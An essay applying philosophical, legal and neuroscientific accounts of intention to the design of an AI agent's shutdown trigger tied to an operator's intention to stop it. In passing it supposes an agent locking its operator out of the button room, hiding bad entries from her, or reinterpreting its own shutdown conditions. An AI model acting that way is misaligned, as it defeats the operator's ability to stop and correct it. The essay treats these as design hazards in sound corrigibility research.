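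It isn't irrational to keep both a plan to return the books and a plan to renew them. But you can't do both, and it is irrational to fully intend two things that you know exclude each other. You still have intentions, because it would be a mistake to leave the books or the laptop behind while you keep both plans. Holton concludes that you partially intend each. He defines an intention as partial if it is meant to achieve some end and you also have at least one alternative intention for achieving that end.

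The idea of partial intention comes from belief. Holton writes in *Bibliography* that partial intention stands to full intention much as partial belief stands to full belief. People partially believe that it will rain if they treat both rain and no rain as live possibilities. Nobody expects both to come true, and Holton thinks it equally unreasonable to expect that everything people partially intend could happen together.

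You pack the books as carefully as you would if returning them were your only plan. Your intention is partial in this sense because it has a rival, not because it is weak, so there is no strength for a designer to measure. A trigger should depend on the end that the rival plans share. If Mara prepares both to press the button and to ask the IT department to cut the agent's access, she partially intends each method but fully intends to stop the agent, so the trigger should come on.

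Suppose instead that her goal is accurate records. She could stop the agent now, or let it finish and correct the errors tonight. She prepares for both by moving her chair nearer to the button and asking a colleague to stay late. Stopping the agent is now one of two rival plans, so on Holton's definition she only partially intends it. The definition doesn't help the designer decide whether a partial intention is enough to trigger shutdown.

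### Ordinary intentions with more complicated contents

Archer argues that ordinary intentions can explain the library case. Fully intending to return the books and fully intending to renew them would be inconsistent. A single intention to return *or* renew them would be consistent, but it wouldn't explain why you need to pack both the books and the laptop, since either would be enough. In Archer's view, adding a back-up intention to renew the books if you don't return them doesn't help, because it is logically the same as an intention to return or renew them. Archer instead proposes that you fully intend to keep your borrowing rights and also intend to *try* each method. Trying to return the books doesn't rule out trying to renew them, and you need the books for one attempt and the laptop for the other.

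Holton had already rejected this solution. Holton argues that it would be strange to speak of trying to get the books to the library when no obstacle, such as a siege, stands in the way, and that if you arrive home with them still in your bag, you did not even try. Archer replies that a bad memory is also an obstacle, and that people can intend to try something and then fail to try. To show that intending to try is demanding enough, Archer describes Emma, who has $500 at an auction but stops bidding for a vase, and so stops trying to buy it, when the price passes $350. On this view, trying means doing everything in your power that you think necessary, so you can't intend to try to return the books and also decide to leave them behind.

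This solution fits the library case better than Mara's. The cyclist is unsure of succeeding, and "try" expresses that doubt well. Mara can press the button whenever she likes, but she is unsure whether she should.

In a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet thinks that full intentions cover such cases if one describes their contents correctly. The cyclist intends to return the books if he remembers and to renew them if he forgets. The same reply covers simultaneous attempts. Someone who faces double doors that open only one way may push one door and pull the other at once. They fully intend to push, to pull, and to open the doors by one of these actions.

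Mara's situation is closer to the one that Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes. He is going either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria. They are on at the same time, and he can't yet tell which will be better. This is unlike choosing between two cookies on a tray when either will do, because he has a reason to keep both trips possible and may have to spend money on each. Ferrero spells out the content of his intention, which amounts to the following plan:

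- Pursue both options until you know which is better, or until you can no longer pursue both.
- Then continue only with the better one.
- If neither has turned out better by the time they conflict, take either.

He believes throughout that he can't do both in the end. He is fully committed to the plan, and if he gives up Austria because Italy proves better, he is still carrying out his intention.

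Ferrero also answers Holton's argument about explanation. In that argument's example, a storm has brought down a tree, and its owner considers levering it aside, sawing it up, dragging it away or calling a tree company. Holton thinks that only a partial intention to use the company can explain why the owner phones it. Ferrero replies that a full intention to keep several methods open explains the call just as well, because using the company is one of the methods. The full intention also explains the timing better. The owner may phone now because they will be busy later preparing to saw the tree, and a partial intention to use the company doesn't involve sawing.

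On Ferrero's view, Mara fully intends to keep both plans open until she knows which is better. She doesn't yet intend to stop the agent, so the trigger is definitely off. This seems the most useful description for a designer, because it accounts for both of her preparations without adding a new mental state. It also gives designers a reason not to take people's words too literally, since, as Ferrero notes, people often mention only the part of a plan that matters to the listener. If Mara tells a colleague "I'm going to stop it, so please keep the way to the button clear", she may be reporting only half of her plan, and an agent that overheard her could stop too soon.

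The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes another view, that people can fully intend both plans because good reasons sometimes outweigh the demand for consistency. On this view, Mara would fully intend to stop the agent while also preparing to let it finish, so the trigger would activate. Her preparations are the same as before, so the designer would have to choose between these descriptions to know whether the agent should shut down.

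### Giving an intention a number

Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, argues that intentions come in degrees. The original preface paradox is about belief. A historian has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that at least one is false. She seems reasonable, although her beliefs can't all be true.

In Goldstein's version, Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals but can afford tickets for only 19. She plans each visit in detail, because she is sure that a strike or a special event will prevent one of them. She intends to visit each cathedral and also intends to skip at least one. This breaks a pair of widely accepted rules. One forbids intending both to do something and not to do it. The other requires people who intend two things to intend them together. Applied repeatedly, this second rule would commit Susan to visiting all 20.

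Goldstein's solution is to measure intentions from 0 to 1, require the numbers to obey the laws of probability, and count somebody as fully intending an action when its number is high enough. Suppose, for simplicity, that Susan will skip exactly one cathedral and that each is equally likely to be the one. Her intention to visit any particular cathedral can then have degree

19 / 20 = 0.95

while her intention to visit all 20 has degree 0. With a cut-off of 0.9, she fully intends each visit but not the complete tour. Mara's two plans work out differently. She can't both stop the agent now and let it finish, so her degrees of intention for the two can't add up to more than 1. If the cut-off is above one half, she can't fully intend both.

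Cases like Susan's can keep a shutdown trigger from firing. Suppose Mara supervises 20 agents and decides to stop one because the server can run only 19, but she hasn't chosen which. She fully intends to stop one of them, but she might intend to stop any particular agent only to degree 1/20. If each agent checks only whether she intends to stop *it*, all 20 will keep running.

To explain where the numbers come from, Goldstein uses three tendencies that Bratman associates with intending. People who intend to do something tend to do it, tend not to reconsider it, and tend to look for ways to do it. The strength of each tendency is the proportion of relevant possible situations in which the person behaves that way. The degree of an intention is a weighted sum, where the weights add up to 1:

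degree = w₁ × (does it) + w₂ × (does not reconsider) + w₃ × (looks for means)

Suppose that at 14:10 Mara's figures are 0.6 for pressing the button, 0.3 for not reconsidering and 0.9 for looking for a way to stop the agent. With equal weights, her degree of intention is 0.6. If half the weight goes to not reconsidering and a quarter to each of the others, it is about 0.53. If half goes instead to looking for a way to stop the agent, with a quarter for each of the others, it is about 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.65, only the last choice of weights would trigger shutdown. Goldstein thinks the correct weights are probably vague and vary with context. A designer would therefore have to choose the weights and the range of relevant situations as well as the cut-off, so this trigger involves more arbitrary choices than a threshold for desire.

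Goldstein also gives an argument for requiring the numbers to obey the laws of probability. It starts from the idea that intentions aim at what is good, much as beliefs aim at what is true. Ideal intentions would give 1 to every action that belongs to the best outcome and 0 to every other action. One can measure how far somebody falls short by squaring the gap for each action and adding up the squares. Suppose Mara intends to stop the agent to degree 0.8 and to let it run to degree 0.6, which adds up to 1.4. Counting only these two actions, her total is

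(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.40 if stopping is best

(0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.80 if letting it run is best

If her degrees were 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.72. These are lower whichever action is best, so her original degrees were worse than they needed to be.

The calculation shows how degrees of intention should fit together if they exist, but it is less convincing as evidence that they do. The requirement that the numbers for doing something and not doing it add up to 1 is natural for belief. If Mara thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, she should think there is a 70 per cent chance of no rain. But before she has considered stopping the agent, she seems to intend neither to stop it nor to leave it running. Archer notes that Holton himself saw that a partial belief always comes with a partial belief in the opposite, whereas people have to form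 a second partial intention separately.

Susan might instead intend to visit each cathedral if it is open, or intend only to try to visit each one. Goldstein finds the second description less plausible as the number of plans grows, and asks what she would intend if she learned that she couldn't even try them all. His other example is harder to explain in these ways. Sam has 100 carefully chosen New Year's resolutions, and an all-knowing demon assures her that at least one would be terrible for her. The demon offers to prevent a terrible one without saying which. Sam accepts, and she still seems to intend each resolution.

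### Strength of will and the edges of a decision

Carruthers argues in *The Will*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, that intentions have no strength of their own. An intention can be harder to give up because other plans depend on it or because it serves something the person values greatly, but this support comes from outside the intention. Willpower, the ability to carry out intentions despite temptation, does vary. It grows as the front of the brain matures during adolescence and beyond, and stress or alcohol can weaken it.

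If Carruthers is right, tiredness may lead Mara to abandon an intention she would have carried out when rested, even though the intention is no weaker. An agent that judged the strength of her intention by how likely she was to press the button would therefore partly be measuring her tiredness. Goldstein's formula has the same weakness, because one of the tendencies it counts is doing what one intends. He acknowledges a related problem, that someone can strongly intend to do something so difficult that they would rarely succeed, and suggests counting attempts instead. However, the studies Carruthers cites are mostly about self-control, so they support his view of willpower better than his view that intentions have no degrees.

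If intentions are all or nothing, a designer doesn't have to choose a cut-off for their strength, and much of Mara's afternoon becomes easier to classify. At 14:00 she doesn't intend to stop the agent, and at 14:15 she does. The borderline cases occur when an intention is beginning or ending, and they can arise because the features Bratman associates with intention don't have to appear together. At 14:10 a plan to press the button may already be controlling Mara's hand while she is still asking herself whether to go through with it.

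Carruthers's description of movement makes such a moment plausible. When a plan to move becomes active, the brain begins to suppress competing plans, but only partly, so Mara can still draw back her hand. In that case the doubt about her intention may last only a second or two. On Goldstein's account, she can have some degree of intention throughout the quarter of an hour, and the designer's cut-off determines when the trigger activates. A second or two of doubt will rarely matter while the agent is copying records, but it would if the agent were about to delete the old database at 14:10.

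## Does an intention to stop on some condition count?

At 14:05 Mara says she will stop the agent if she sees one more bad entry. Whether this should activate the shutdown trigger depends partly on what she means, because the same sentence can express different states of mind.

### What Mara might mean

She may have already decided, in which case she has a conditional intention, and the "if" is part of what she intends. She may instead be putting the decision off, so that one more bad entry will make her consider whether to stop the agent. Or she may only be predicting what she will do, as a colleague who knows her well could.

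Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, distinguishes conditional intentions from predictions. Someone with a conditional intention already has an intention, and the condition is part of its content, whereas someone making a prediction only expects to form an intention if the condition holds. In one of Ferrero's examples from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*, Donna Anna gets as far as thinking that she will kill Don Giovanni if he killed her father, but she wants to sleep on it. She has suspended her reasoning, so she doesn't yet have even a conditional intention.

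The differences show when another bad entry appears.

| What Mara has at 14:05 | When she sees another bad entry | If she then lets the agent carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional intention | She should stop the agent, with no need for a new decision | She has changed her mind or failed to do what she intended |
| A plan to decide later | She starts to decide | She has done what she planned |
| A prediction about herself | She expects to decide to stop it | Her prediction was wrong |

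Some uses of "if" put no real condition on an intention. Suppose Mara is locked out of the room with the stop button and says "I'll stop it if I can get this door open". She has decided to stop the agent and only needs to get through the door. Ferrero calls an open door a precondition, something that must be true for her to be able to act. "I'll stop it if it makes another bad entry" states a restrictive condition instead, because she could stop the agent without another bad entry but doesn't intend to. An agent that treated the two alike would keep working while its operator tried to open the door.

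### Before the condition holds

Suppose Mara has made up her mind. One might still say that she intends nothing until she believes the condition holds. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington treats conditional commands similarly. Someone who says "If the alarm rings, clear the corridor" has commanded nothing unless the alarm rings. Edgington suggests extending the idea to promises, desires and other attitudes. If it also covered intentions, Mara's intention to stop the agent would be suspended until another bad entry appeared.

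Ferrero rejects this view because a conditional intention places requirements on a person as soon as she forms it. If Mara intends to stop the agent at the next bad entry, she has to watch the entries and stay near the button, and she should turn down a meeting on another floor at 14:10. She also can't rationally keep the intention if she believes she would be unable to stop the agent when the time came. A suspended intention wouldn't explain these requirements. Seeing a bad entry only makes the requirement on her more specific, because she then has to stop the agent and not just be ready to.

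This argument works best when preparation takes some effort. Mara is already at her desk with the button in front of her, so she may have nothing to do until an entry appears. Ferrero calls such intentions "practically idle" and grants that they work as suspended ones would. Her behavior might then not reveal which view is right. Under both views, a shutdown trigger should let the agent keep copying at 14:05. They differ over whether she already has a commitment that the agent could frustrate, for instance by locking the door.

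A designer who writes her intention into the agent's goal also has to avoid reading "if" the way logicians do. They count the statement "if there is another bad entry, Mara stops the agent" as true whenever there is no other bad entry. If Mara's intention were only to make that statement true, she would carry it out by letting the agent finish a perfect transfer. Ferrero discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive. On the logician's reading, the nurse could carry out this intention by killing the patient. The nurse's professional duties may explain what is wrong with this example, so Ferrero doesn't rely on it. He argues that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and that people achieve nothing merely because a condition fails. If no more bad entries appear, Mara's intention becomes moot, and she has neither carried it out nor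 failed to.

People have hardly any unconditional intentions, which is a problem for the simplest rule, that only unconditional intentions turn on the trigger. Even at 14:15 Mara would not press the button if a colleague shouted that doing so would erase both databases. Klass, a legal scholar, makes the same point about someone who intends to go to a meeting, but not if something more important comes up. Ferrero thinks that nearly all intentions have unstated conditions of this kind, and that the conditions stay in place after they come true. In his example, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if Don Giovanni tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. If Masetto learns halfway through the beating that Don Giovanni never tried to, his intention no longer requires him to continue. It would still require this if it had become an intention to beat Don Giovanni no matter what.

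Ferrero calls an intention "circumstantially unconditional" when the person believes its conditions are met. This gives the designer a better rule, which is that the trigger should turn on when Mara believes all her conditions for stopping the agent are met and she intends to stop it now. Under this rule, the trigger is off at 14:05 and on at 14:15. It also turns on while she is still trying to open a locked door. If she later finds that the entry was correct, her intention becomes conditional again and the trigger turns off, though the agent may already have stopped.

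Ludwig's *Reply to Ferrero* argues against reading people's reasons for an intention into its content. On that view, a bad entry may be Mara's reason for deciding to stop the agent without being a condition on her stopping it. She would then still have the intention after discovering that the entry was correct, at least until she reconsidered. The two views disagree about whether the trigger is still on between her discovery and her next decision.

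Unstated conditions can also leave gaps in what a person intends. Suppose the agent copies a mistake that was already in the old database. Mara may never have thought about whether her warning covers this case. Ferrero holds that people can often answer such questions with little thought, but that they sometimes have to work out an answer they didn't already have. If Mara has to do that, the agent can't discover what her intention implies until she has settled the question.

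### A doubtful entry and an unnoticed one

Suppose the doubtful entry at 14:10 is for a patient called José, whose name the agent has copied as "Jose". Staff will still find the right patient, but the new record doesn't match the old one. The word "bad" has no exact boundary, and this entry may be a borderline case. So it can be indeterminate whether the condition holds, even if Mara has a definite intention to stop the agent when it does.

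On Ferrero's account, whether Mara is committed to stopping the agent depends on her view of the entry. A person with a conditional intention has to act only if they take the condition to hold, either by believing it or by accepting it for the purpose of deciding what to do. Mara is therefore committed to stopping the agent if she thinks "that's bad enough", even though another careful supervisor might have let the entry pass, but not if she thinks "that's only an accent". She can also treat the entry as bad to be on the safe side, without quite believing that it is.

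This settles many borderline cases, because people often form a view even when the meaning of a word leaves the question open. It doesn't settle the case where Mara reached for the button and drew back. She may have briefly thought the entry was bad, or she may never have reached a view. The agent could get a definite answer by counting every changed character as a bad entry, but that would be its own standard and could stop the whole transfer over one changed accent.

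The condition can also come true without Mara noticing. At 14:07, while she is on the phone, the agent records a patient's blood group as A instead of O. Taken literally, "if I see one more bad entry" hasn't come true, because she hasn't seen it. If she had said "if there is one more bad entry", the condition would hold, but she still wouldn't know it was time to act. She probably cares more about the mistake than about seeing it, and mentioned seeing it because that is how she expected to find out.

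A trigger that depends on Mara's intention stays off at 14:07 under either wording. If the trigger depends on the bad entry itself, it turns on, but the agent then treats her remark as a standing order to stop itself, which she may not have meant to give. The agent would do better to show her the entry and let her respond. Utility indifference gives it no reason to do this, so the designer would have to provide one.

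The agent can also affect whether the condition is met. Copying more carefully, so that no bad entries occur, doesn't conflict with Mara's intention. Similarly, Ferrero allows that Masetto can prepare to beat Don Giovanni while doing his best to prevent the seduction. Hiding bad entries is different, because the event Mara was preparing for has happened and she can't respond to it.

### A decision or a decision put off

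Courts have long applied rules that depend on what somebody intends. In *Cunliffe v Goodman* (1950), an English landlord claimed damages because a tenant had not kept a building in repair. Under a 1927 Act, the tenant would owe nothing if the landlord was about to demolish the building, making the repairs worthless. An earlier case had made this depend on what the landlord intended when the lease ended. Duff explains in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* that the landlord had applied for licences to demolish and replace the building, but she might not get them, and the project might not be profitable.

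The Court of Appeal found that the landlord had no settled intention to demolish. Lord Justice Asquith said that to intend something is to decide to bring it about, as far as one can, with a reasonable prospect of succeeding by one's own will, so nobody can intend that tomorrow's weather will be fine. People also don't yet intend something if they are still exploring their options and waiting for financial information before they decide. He said the landlord's project had never left the "zone of contemplation".

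The landlord could have said she intended to demolish if the figures were good enough. But if she still had to decide what counted as good enough, the "if" would only have hidden the fact that she hadn't made up her mind. Mara's remark has the same weakness. If by "one more bad entry" she means an entry with a wrong name, date or blood group, she has already decided what will make her stop the agent. But if she means an entry bad enough to make her want to stop it, she has left most of the decision for later. Her conditional intention becomes more like a plan to decide as its condition gets vaguer.

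Asquith's requirement of a reasonable prospect of success makes sense for a landlord whose project depends on other people's permission. But a shutdown trigger based on it would fail if the agent locked Mara out of the button room, as would one based on Bratman's account of intention.

Courts applied Asquith's definition well beyond disputes about repairs. Duff describes how Lord Hailsham used it in a murder case and the Court of Appeal followed it in deciding what counts as an attempt to cause bodily harm. But Duff also finds that courts of that period sometimes used "intention" more broadly, to include results that a person merely foresaw as probable.

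### Which conditions matter

In *S Franses Ltd v The Cavendish Hotel (London) Ltd*, a 2018 UK Supreme Court case, the landlord had certainly made a decision. A tapestry dealer rented the ground floor and basement of a London building, and the landlord ran the rest as a hotel. Under a 1954 Act, a business tenant can obtain a new lease unless the landlord establishes one of seven grounds for refusal. One is that the landlord intends to demolish or rebuild the premises and could not reasonably do so without regaining possession.

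The hotel drew up building works to fit this ground. They included lowering part of the basement floor, which would only have created an impractical step, and replacing an internal wall with a similar one. The works would have cost about £777,000, plus £324,000 in compensation to the tenant. Nobody could have used the altered space without planning permission, which the hotel did not intend to seek. Its main witness admitted that the scheme's only purpose was to satisfy the Act.

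The trial judge found that the hotel genuinely intended to carry out the works if it needed them to remove the tenant, and the High Court agreed that this was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Sumption's "acid test" was whether the landlord would intend to do the same works if the tenant left voluntarily. The hotel would not, so it lacked the firm and settled intention that the Act requires. Lord Sumption objected to this condition because it depended on whether the tenant claimed the right that the Act protects. He did not object to conditional intentions in general.

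By the time of the trial, the tenant clearly would not leave, so the hotel's condition was met, and the lower courts thought this was enough. The Supreme Court asked instead what the hotel would have done if the tenant had left. Ferrero uses the same kind of question to show that a condition remains part of an intention after it has been met.

Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result, saw a difficulty with such questions. After a long legal fight, a company's directors may not have considered what they would do if the tenant left. A witness could honestly tell the court that they don't waste time on irrelevant possibilities. The landlord may then have no intention about that case for a judge to discover. Lord Briggs's solution was to examine the landlord's purpose in planning the works, which is part of its present state of mind. When the only purpose is to remove the tenant, the court can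 conclude that the landlord would not carry out the works if the tenant left.

In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that a conditional intention could count. François Holloway and an armed accomplice followed cars until they parked, and the accomplice then threatened to shoot the drivers unless they handed over the keys. Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence. The accomplice testified that they planned not to hurt anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Federal law made it a crime to take a car by force or intimidation "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The trial judge told the jury that an intention to harm drivers who refused was enough, and the jury convicted Holloway.

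The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens reasoned that Congress wanted to deter carjacking, and that a law covering only robbers who meant to hurt their victims whatever happened would miss most carjackings. He also relied on earlier cases, especially one from Illinois in 1912, in which a union organizer pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and stopped work. The court in that case found an intent to kill. Stevens drew from these cases the principle that defendants can't escape such a charge by making their threat depend on a condition they had no right to impose.

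Justice Scalia replied that nobody uses the word "intend" in this way. People don't say they intend to go to a seriously ill friend's funeral next week, although they would go if the friend died. In his view, "intent" on its own never covers plans that depend on something the person hopes won't happen. He also gave the example of a man who buys cocaine for himself and tells his wife he could always resell it if they needed money. Under the majority's approach, the man might be guilty of possessing it with intent to distribute. By Scalia's test, Mara doesn't intend to stop the agent at 14:05 if she hopes the remaining entries will be good.

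The two courts ruled differently largely because the laws had different purposes. The American law was meant to deter armed threats, and a robber who will shoot anyone who resists is dangerous even if nobody does. The British law protects tenants, and it would protect few of them if landlords could rely on works planned only to defeat a tenant's claim. Stevens cites a rule from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, under which a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

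A designer can apply this rule to shutdown. The harm to prevent is an agent carrying on after its operator has decided it should stop. At 14:05, Mara has decided that the agent should carry on unless she sees another bad entry, so that harm has not arisen, and the trigger should stay off until she takes an entry to be bad. A rule that forbids the agent from locking the button room has a different purpose, which is to keep her able to act on her intention later, so it could sensibly count that intention from 14:05.

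### What an agent could borrow from the courts

Each of these legal rules tests intention at a particular time. In *Cunliffe* it was the end of the lease, and in *Holloway* it was the moment the robbers demanded or took the car. In disputes over new leases it is the date of the hearing. Lord Briggs mentions an earlier case in which a company proved its intention by a board meeting held a week after the hearing started. A court therefore doesn't have to establish when an intention began or how often it wavered. If a landlord wins and then honestly changes their mind, the tenant has no remedy.

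An agent has no equivalent of a hearing date, because it could stop at any moment. Its designer could add fixed checks, for example before each batch of records and before it deletes anything. The agent would then not have to interpret every movement Mara makes, but it could miss a decision made between checks, and one of the checks might fall at 14:10.

Courts also have outward evidence, such as licence applications, board minutes and an accomplice's testimony. An agent can have messages, logs and camera images, and it can ask Mara what she wants while she is still deciding. Landlords often give the court a written undertaking to carry out their works, and judges have long treated this as a reliable sign that the landlord means to do so. The hotel's undertaking was sincere, but it didn't show that the works depended on the tenant's staying. A camera can show that Mara reached for the button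 without showing whether she had decided to press it. Scalia thought that juries would have even more trouble with conditional intentions, because they would have to work out what a robber planned to do in a situation that the robber hoped to avoid and might never have considered.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines the result. American prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a robber who made a threat would at least have tried to carry it out if necessary. Under the 1954 Act, a landlord has to prove an intention to rebuild. In *Cunliffe*, the 1927 Act protected the tenant only on proof that the building was coming down, so the landlord should have benefited from her own indecision. Lord Sumption, in his brief summary of the case, describes the landlord as having failed, which is hard to reconcile with the 1927 Act.

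A designer can easily give an agent a burden of proof. The agent could stop unless the evidence shows that Mara wants it to continue, or continue unless the evidence shows that she has decided to stop it. Either rule works whether her intention is unknown or indeterminate, since nobody can prove it. But the agent would be following the rule rather than her intention, and the designer would have to choose between the rules by comparing the harm from stopping wrongly with the harm from continuing wrongly.

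A judge also has to decide one way or the other. The 1954 Act requires the court to grant the tenant a new lease if the landlord's case fails and to refuse one if it succeeds. An agent has to decide too, because it either copies the next record or doesn't. But it lacks a judge's independence, since it would be deciding whether its own task should end. Utility indifference could remove its stake in the answer, or a separate program could decide instead. Neither the agent nor the program would have a judge's authority to settle the matter for the people involved, and Mara would have no reason to accept that she had intended something just because a program found that she had.

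Courts can also take their time and correct one another. The tapestry dealer asked for a new lease in March 2015, and the Supreme Court ruled in December 2018. By then the facts were clear, and the judges disagreed only about what kind of intention the Act required. The Supreme Court decided this by considering the Act's purpose. An agent that did the same at 14:10 would be reinterpreting its own shutdown conditions while still running, so its designer needs to specify in advance which conditional intentions count.

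## Is there a fact while a person wavers or a team disagrees?

A court can look for an intention on a fixed date, but an agent has to track its operator's intention as it changes. Mara's may have changed when she drew back from the button at 14:10. A team can also waver, when some members want to stop the agent and others don't.

### Dropping an intention or failing to act on it

Bratman thinks that people tend not to reconsider what they have decided. According to Ginet, Bratman judges whether someone was right to reopen a question by whether they acted on habits that serve people well in the long run, even if those habits misfire this time. Holton agrees about ordinary intentions and describes their stability as a threshold. News worth weighing while a person is deciding may be too slight to reopen the question afterwards. If Mara is still deciding when a colleague tells her that the transfer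 is 90 per cent complete, she may decide to let the agent finish. If she has just decided to stop the agent, she can reasonably ignore the news.

A moment of doubt therefore doesn't end an intention. Mara's information and unease at 14:10 also don't determine whether she intends to stop the agent, because she might have the same information and unease whether or not she had already settled the question. An agent would learn more from what she had settled earlier than from her expression at that moment.

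Holton calls an intention a resolution if it comes with a second intention, not to abandon the first when an expected temptation arises. Suppose Mara knows she is reluctant to interrupt a nearly finished job. At 14:05 she resolves to stop the agent at the next bad entry and to disregard that reluctance. If she then gives in to it without good reason, Holton would call this weakness of will. Philosophers have more often defined weakness of will as acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Holton points out that temptation tends to change that judgement too, so at 14:10 Mara may sincerely think it best to let the agent finish.

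There are therefore several possible explanations of why she drew back.

| What happened at 14:10 | Did Mara intend to stop the agent? | Trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She had decided to stop it, saw that only an accent was missing, and thought again | Yes, until she reopened the question | Off |
| She had decided to stop it and still meant to, but her nerve failed for a moment | Yes, and she still does | On |
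| She had resolved to stop it, and her reluctance talked her out of it | Yes, until she gave in | Off |
| She had not decided anything, and reached on an impulse | No | Off |
| She had resolved to let it finish, and suppressed an impulse to stop it | No | Off |

*The Compass of Commitment* (2025) describes how people who struggle to stay committed to something have to inhibit movements that would conflict with it. If Mara was doing this in the last row, she carried out her intention by drawing back. In the third row, she gave up her resolution, though for a bad reason. An agent that stopped anyway would be holding her to a decision she no longer stood by, and an operator is presumably entitled to change her mind for a bad reason.

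In each of these cases there is a fact about what Mara intended, although an observer might struggle to discover it. But people can also reopen a question gradually. Mara is not yet reconsidering when a doubt crosses her mind, but she clearly is when she sits down with a colleague to go through the arguments again. Suppose that between 14:10 and 14:15 she keeps the wards on paper notes, as if the agent were about to stop, which suggests that the question is closed. During the same minutes she also asks a colleague whether she is overreacting, which suggests that it is open. Nothing else about her may settle whether the question is open or closed, and the case stays borderline for those minutes.

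People's expectations about their own later reasoning can also affect whether they have an intention. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, somebody offers you a huge sum of money if, on Monday, you form the intention to drink a toxin on Wednesday. You will receive the money on Tuesday, so by Wednesday you will have no reason to drink. A shutdown trigger that depends on intention could create similar cases. Suppose the agent makes a full backup as soon as it detects that Mara intends to stop it at 15:00. She wants the backup, but she also wants the agent to keep running afterwards.

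Bratman argues that it is never rational to form such an intention. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes two principles that might support this. The stronger one rules out any intention that you believe you should revise if you reconsider it when the time comes. According to Ginet, Holton rejects this principle because it would also rule out ordinary resolutions. The weaker one rules out only intentions that you believe you should both reconsider and revise. Ginet also explains why the two kinds of case differ. Someone who makes an ordinary resolution regards the later change of judgement as a mistake, but Mara knows in advance that she would be right to let the agent run after the backup. If she knows that she will reconsider, she probably can't form the intention and can only pretend to.

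### What experiments show about the moment of decision

Mara's reach and withdrawal take perhaps a second, and neuroscientists have studied movements on this timescale for decades. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports on five students who flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. The potential is too faint to see reliably in a single trial, so the researchers averaged it over series of 40.

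In series where the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active. The students placed the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity, roughly 350 milliseconds after the potential began. When they timed a faint pulse to the skin in the same way, their error averaged only about 50 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

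On this reading, Mara's brain might have begun to stop the agent before she was aware of it. But the experiment doesn't clearly measure intention. The researchers described the experience to the students as an urge, intention or decision, and the students mostly called it "wanting" or an "urge". They also sometimes had urges they didn't act on. A trigger that responded to such an urge would be closer to a desire trigger with a very low threshold.

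Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explain the readiness potential differently. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. If x is the level of activity, then over a short time Δt

change in x = (I − kx) × Δt + random noise

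The term I is a steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold, but random fluctuations eventually carry it across by chance. Researchers who average backwards from each movement select only the stretches that ended in a crossing. Because the noise varies slowly, x was usually already high shortly before the crossing, so the average rises smoothly even if the person was not preparing anything.

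To test this, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do a version of Libet's task in which they sometimes heard an unpredictable click and had to press a button at once. Before the click, the electrical signal was already further in the direction of the readiness potential on the trials with the fastest responses than on those with the slowest. This is what one would expect if the fast responses occurred when activity happened to be near the threshold already. The researchers say their results show that the potential could reflect random fluctuations but don't prove that it does.

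If they are right, a scan of Mara's brain half a second before her reach would not reveal a decision, because the same activity could have died away without movement. Schurger and colleagues suggest reserving the word "decision" for the moment the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. This gives the decision a precise time, but it is a proposal about how to use the word. They also accept that a person can cancel the movement after the crossing, just as removing a domino near the end of a row can stop the fall after the first has tipped.

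People can change their minds after their hand has started to move. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) asked three people to judge whether a cloud of flickering dots was drifting left or right and to move a handle to the matching target, in 1,500 test trials each. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so no new information could arrive. On some trials the hand set off towards one target and then curved round to the other, and most of these changes corrected a mistake. Because information takes time to process, what people saw in the last 300 to 400 milliseconds before the dots vanished came too late for the first choice but could still reverse it.

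In their model, evidence for one side counts as positive and evidence for the other as negative. A person chooses the first side when the total reaches +B, and reverses the choice only if late evidence pushes the total down to a second boundary. For these three people, the second boundary lay between 0 and −B, so they switched only once the evidence favoured the other side by some margin. This resembles Holton's threshold for reconsidering, though on a far smaller scale. It also suggests an account of 14:10, in which Mara sees that a name is wrong, starts to reach, and a fraction of a second later registers that only the accent is missing. She would then have made one decision and replaced it with another, and there would be a fact about each. Resulaj and colleagues caution that their mechanism doesn't explain some changes of mind, such as those that depend on remembering something or applying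 different values.

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) looked for the last moment at which a person can cancel a movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same research group, describes the experiment as a duel. Ten people won a point for pressing a floor button with their foot while a light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. A computer learned to recognise the brain activity that came before a press, and then turned the light red whenever it predicted one. People then pressed before the light changed in about one third of trials, down from about two thirds. They could nearly always hold still if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it changed later, they started to move but sometimes stopped partway.

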